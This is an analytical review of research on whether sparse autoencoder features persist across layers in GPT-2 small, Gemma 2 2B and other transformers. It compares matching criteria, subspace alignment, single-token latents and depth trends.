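In GPT-2 small, 86.8% of the latents at layer 0 have no match at layer 1. Only 16.0% of those at layer 1 have no match at layer 2, and at later steps 60 to 70% of latents persist. In Gemma 2 2B, 82.8% have no match from layer 0 to layer 1 and 51.9% have none from layer 1 to layer 2, but in later layers fewer than 5% have no match.

A cosine of 0.3 is a lenient standard, since it allows directions 73 degrees apart. Chance alone would rarely produce it, because the best match for a random direction among GPT-2's 24,576 latents would have a cosine of about 0.16, and lower still in Gemma's wider stream. But real latents are more similar to each other than random directions are. In the smallest dictionary that Lawson and colleagues trained, the average cosine between nearest neighbours was 0.275. Some of the later matches could therefore link unrelated latents,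 whereas at the first step most latents don't reach even 0.3.

Cho and colleagues suggest that layer 0 represents each token's identity, before attention has brought in information from other positions. This fits GPT-2, where the layer 0 SAE takes bare embeddings as input, as its Neuronpedia listing confirms, and the next SAE takes the stream after a full block. But Laptev and colleagues describe the Gemma SAEs as taking the stream after each layer, so attention has already acted once by "layer 0". The break in Gemma comes one block later and continues into the next step, so it needs another explanation.

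In GPT-2, the large size of the first block's output may explain much of the break. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* lists each SAE's sparsity loss, which is proportional to the sum of its activations. The loss is nine times as high at layer 1 as at layer 0, although the average number of active latents rises only from 12 to 15. If decoder directions have length 1 at both layers, a typical active latent adds a vector about 7.5 times as long at layer 1 as at layer 0. Suppose a token's embedding contributes a vector of length 1 and the first block adds a perpendicular vector of length 7.4. The original vector is still fully present in the sum, but its cosine with the sum is only 0.13, well below the threshold.

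The same table makes two other explanations less likely. The two SAEs are about equally sparse, so unequal sparsity can't be the main cause. Dead latents make up 20% of the layer 0 dictionary and may have no meaningful match, but even if all of them are unmatched, 83.5% of the live latents are unmatched too. By contrast, dead latents make up 16.6% of the layer 1 dictionary, about the same as the 16.0% of its latents with no match at layer 2, so nearly all the live latents might persist from layer 1 to layer 2.

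### Subspaces and individual latents

Cho and colleagues also compared whole dictionaries. At each layer they found the 50 directions along which the decoder directions vary most. These span a 50-dimensional subspace of the stream, and the researchers measured how well the subspaces of neighbouring layers line up:

alignment = (1/50) Σ_i cos θ_i

The θ_i are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already used. Alignment is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional stream have an alignment of about 0.85 × √(50/d), which gives the last row of the table.

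| Step | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Layer 3 to 4 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Layer 4 to 5 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Later steps, average | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Random subspaces | 0.22 | 0.13 |

At GPT-2's first step, the alignment is barely above chance, which agrees with the latent matches. After that, the two measures seem to contradict each other. GPT-2's subspaces align almost perfectly in the later layers, although 30 to 40% of its latents there have no match. Gemma's subspaces align only about halfway, although more than 95% of its later latents have a match.

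Cho and colleagues don't explain the gap between the models, but the choice of 50 directions could produce it. The variation in Gemma's dictionaries might be spread almost evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, all of which persist. Small differences between layers would then determine which 50 rank highest. If two layers' top 50 shared 25 directions, the alignment would be 25/50 = 0.5, even though both layers still had all 100. In GPT-2, a few dozen directions may account for so much of the variation that the same 50 rank highest at every layer. Individual latents could still rotate within the subspace spanned by those 50, or change in the other 718 dimensions, without lowering the score.

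Alignment is therefore a poor guide to how many individual features persist. A fairer comparison would use enough directions in each model to cover a fixed share of the variation, such as 90%.

### Two criteria on the same dictionaries

Balcells and colleagues used the same GPT-2 SAEs as Cho and colleagues, but required a correlation of 0.95 between two latents' activations to count them as a match. By that standard, turnover reaches 80% in the later layers, whereas Cho and colleagues find that 60 to 70% of latents persist there.

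Both results can be right. Suppose a latent for French text at layer 7 has a counterpart at layer 8, and the cosine between their directions is 0.6. Each fires on 100 tokens, and they share 80, so their correlation is about 0.8. Cho and colleagues would count the layer 7 latent as persisting, while Balcells and colleagues would count it as disappearing and its counterpart as new.

The threshold of 0.3 is also about as arbitrary as 0.95. Cho and colleagues chose 0.3 because it is three times the average similarity of random pairs. Plotting the share of matched latents against the threshold, for both measures, would be more informative than reporting the share at a single threshold for each.

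But the first step in GPT-2 suggests that the two criteria differ in more than strictness. Balcells and colleagues found near-perfect correlations across that step, including 0.992 for two latents that detect the letters "ria", and by their measure turnover peaks in the late layers. If fewer than 80% of latents turn over at the first step, then more than 20% pass their strict test of firing, while only 13% pass the lenient test of direction. At least some features would then keep firing on the same tokens while their directions change almost completely.

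### Opposite trends with depth

Laptev and colleagues offer another view of depth in Gemma 2 2B. They applied the grouping from their removal experiment, based on which matches are active, to every active latent on 5,000 tokens of web text, short stories, mathematics and Python code. The results fall into three zones:

- **Layers 0 to 5:** the origins of latents are uncertain, and the mix of groups changes quickly.
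- **Layers 6 to 15:** the mix is fairly stable.
- **Layers 16 to 25:** a growing share of latents have an active match only in the previous layer's stream. The share with a match only in the MLP output falls after layer 18.

The late layers appear to create fewer new features and inherit more from earlier layers. Llama 3.1 8B shows a similar pattern, with zones at layers 0 to 8, 9 to 16 and 17 to 31.

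These are shares of activations, so a latent that fires often counts many times. Suppose a dictionary has 10 latents that each fire on one token in 10 and all persist, and 90 that each fire on one token in 1,000 and all disappear. Only 10% of the latents persist, but they account for 92% of the activations. Cho and colleagues and Balcells and colleagues count each latent once, so their figures measure something different.

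| Model | Study | What counts as a match | Early layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Cho and colleagues | Decoder cosine of at least 0.3 | 13% matched at the first step, 84% at the second | 60–70% matched |
| GPT-2 small | Balcells and colleagues | Correlation of at least 0.95 | Under half matched | About 20% matched |
| Gemma 2 2B | Cho and colleagues | Decoder cosine of at least 0.3 | 17% matched at the first step, 48% at the second | Over 95% matched |
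| Gemma 2 2B | Laptev and colleagues | Closest latent active on the same token | Origins uncertain | Growing share inherited |

After the first step, whether persistence rises or falls with depth depends more on the model than on the measure. Both GPT-2 studies find less persistence in later layers, and both Gemma studies find more. The choice of measure explains much of the difference in the amount of persistence reported by the two GPT-2 studies, but it can't easily explain why the trends in GPT-2 and Gemma are opposite. The agreement between the Gemma studies is weaker evidence because both use decoder directions from the same collection of SAEs.

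Model size and number of layers might each explain part of the difference, but neither seems to explain all of it. Neighbouring layers are more similar in larger Pythia models, but if size had the same effect here, we would expect Gemma to keep more of its latents than GPT-2 throughout. Between layers 1 and 2, Gemma keeps only 48%, while GPT-2 keeps 84%. Gemma also has 26 layers to GPT-2's 12, so each Gemma layer covers about half as much of the model's depth. If 5% of latents change at each Gemma layer, about 10% would change over the same fraction of depth as one GPT-2 layer, which is still well below the 30 to 40% that change in GPT-2.

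The sparsity of the dictionaries is another possible cause of turnover. In GPT-2, the average number of active latents grows by about 30% per layer from layer 1 to layer 5, then by only 9 to 15% per layer up to layer 9. Matches become rarer after layer 5, whereas they should become more common if unequal sparsity between neighbouring layers were the main cause. The overall level of sparsity could still matter. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that SAEs with the wrong number of active latents learn incorrect features. It estimates that an SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B needs 200 to 250 active latents per token, while most open SAEs have fewer than 100. We don't know whether having too few active latents makes neighbouring dictionaries look more or less alike.

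The random seed that Gemma's SAEs reportedly share could also inflate persistence there. If two latents at neighbouring layers each keep a cosine of 0.55 with their common starting direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.55², or about 0.30, just enough to count as a match. But the SAEs at Gemma's first two layers share the seed too, and most of their latents don't match. For the shared seed to explain the trend, late latents would have to stay much closer to their starting directions than early ones do.

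SAEs trained on the same layer may also agree less at greater depth, which would look like turnover. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of models that process molecules. At layer 1, more than 80% of the smaller dictionary's latents had a match in the larger one with a cosine above 0.9. At other layers, 55 to 65% did. In GPT-2, though, Gerasimov and colleagues varied only the seed and found that latents at layer 10 reappeared more reliably than those at layer 4. Random variation between SAEs is therefore unlikely to be the cause of GPT-2's late turnover.

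None of these explanations is convincing alone, and the evidence can't separate a real difference between the models from a difference between their SAEs. The way researchers train the dictionaries clearly matters, since Kaneko and colleagues obtained a closer correspondence between neighbouring layers by training for it in all eight models they tested. A better comparison would use the same kind of SAE, trained on both models with several seeds, and apply both measures. The effect of sparsity is easier to check because *Gemma Scope* (2024), the collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, already includes several SAEs with different sparsity levels for each layer.

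### Single-token latents

Persistence also varies with the kind of feature. Cho and colleagues define a single-token latent as one that responds mainly to one complete word and its variants, such as "Manhattan". The latent's second-strongest activation must be at least 30% below its strongest, and the same word must account for at least 60% of its 20 strongest examples. Only 364 latents in all of GPT-2 small meet both criteria, and 331 of them are at layer 0.

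Single-token latents keep their directions better than other latents across the first step. Their cosine similarity to the next layer's latents averages 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs, compared with 4.0 for other latents. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may be small. Some pairs in GPT-2 score above 50 standard deviations, and a cosine can't exceed 1, so one standard deviation is at most about 0.02. If it is no larger at the first step, the two groups differ by at most about 0.13 in cosine similarity.

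Pairs with very similar directions also tend to have similar descriptions. Description similarity, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.68 for pairs that scored above 50 and 0.16 for pairs that scored below 5. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages were 0.61 and 0.32. Cho and colleagues describe the high-scoring pairs they inspected, at layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, as mostly single-token latents. Each of these layers has only two single-token latents by their strict definition, so they must have been using the term more loosely here.

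The descriptions may exaggerate how much better single-token latents preserve their meaning. The description contains the word that most strongly activates the latent for 64% of single-token latents and 8% of other latents. Two descriptions naming "Cruz" will look alike, but two accurate descriptions of a complex feature may use different words.

Cho and colleagues also report that single-token latents cluster at layer 0 in GPT-2 but are spread over many layers in Gemma. This contrast is weak evidence, because they used a different detection method for Gemma. That method can detect only latents in the top 1% of their layer by one of its scores. This caps the count at about 164 for each layer of 16,384 latents, so the even spread is partly a result of the method.

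In Gemma 2 2B with Google's SAEs, removing these latents in the first quarter of the model disrupted later layers about seven times as much in total as removing them in the last quarter. But latents in the first quarter have about eight times as many later layers to affect, so the average disruption per layer is similar. The larger total is therefore not evidence that early features have longer-lasting effects.

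### Semantic and surface latents

*fmxcoders* seems at first to show the opposite. Demou and colleagues found that latents that draw on many layers detect concepts, while latents that draw on one layer detect surface patterns. The examples below come from the modified crosscoder for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and are shown with their functional coherence, on the scale from 1 to 8.

| Latent responds to | Functional coherence |
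|---|---|
| Verbs of advocacy, such as "lobbying" and "pleaded" | 7.1 |
| Negative words, such as "regret" and "despise" | 7.0 |
| US states and cities | 6.9 |
| Supernatural beings and powers | 6.7 |
| Digits | 1.0 |
| Short fragments of words | 1.0 |
| Closing brackets and similar marks | 1.0 |

These are selected extremes, so they don't show how strong the relationship is across the whole dictionary. GPT-4o-mini labelled 3,319 latents in this crosscoder as semantic and 4,153 as surface patterns, but Demou and colleagues don't break these counts down by functional coherence.

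The two studies measure different things, so their results are compatible. A surface feature, such as one for closing brackets, could persist perfectly and still have a functional coherence of 1, because the crosscoder needs to read it from only one layer. A semantic feature, such as one for negative emotion, could build up gradually, with each layer adding evidence and turning the feature's direction by 30 degrees. Its functional coherence would be high because the crosscoder benefits from reading all eight layers. The surface feature would be more persistent by Cho and colleagues' measure, but the semantic feature would score higher on Demou and colleagues'.

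The studies also cover different depths. The scores of 10.7 and 4.0 come from the first step in GPT-2, while the crosscoder covers layers 9 to 16 of Gemma. Researchers could test the link directly by comparing how much the decoder directions of semantic and surface latents change within the same crosscoder.

Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity, gives a result closer to that of Cho and colleagues. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) tracked latents from its layer 0 by the similarity of their decoder directions and found that 98.2% lasted three layers or fewer, while the other 1.8% lasted four to ten. Among the shorter-lived latents, 59.6% matched known biological categories, compared with only 3.7% of the longer-lived ones.

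Longer-lived latents in Geneformer seem to have less biological meaning. But if Geneformer has a first-layer break, as the language models do, starting from layer 0 may make the typical lifespan look unusually short. The few long-lived latents could also be false matches if the SAEs shared their starting weights.

### Features that last only a few layers

Some short-lived latents are general, and narrower ones replace them, as with the "evidence" latents described earlier. Balcells and colleagues found a latent at layer 5 of GPT-2 that detects "special" in several contexts, and a related one at layer 7 that responds mainly to "Special" in a law enforcement official's title.

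Other latents, like the one for Estonia, first appear where earlier latents overlap, and have no single close counterpart at the previous layer. A latent for lamb at layer 2 is almost always active together with two latents from layer 1, one for sheep and similar animals and the other for the word "Lamb" next to certain suffixes. A latent for episodes of a television series is similarly related to one for episode numbers and another for references to episodes. But much of the information was already present at earlier layers, since a detector for "lamb" could in principle identify the word from its embedding.

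In Gemma 2 2B, Laptev and colleagues traced a layer 12 latent for London through its nearest neighbours at other layers. The matched latents are described as being about fashion in earlier layers and conferences at layers 17 and 18, so the London meaning seems to last only a few layers. In earlier experiments, strongly amplifying the London latent had produced text about fashion, design and exhibitions. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the latent retains some of the meaning of its predecessors, which would make the change less abrupt than the descriptions imply. But some of the matches could also be wrong, and a single steering result can't rule that out.

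Their chain for weddings changes less. The descriptions in early layers concern official meetings and agreements, but throughout the second half of the model they concern weddings and marriage. This fits the late rise in inherited features in Gemma. The shift could be a real change in meaning, or two descriptions of a feature that always covered both.
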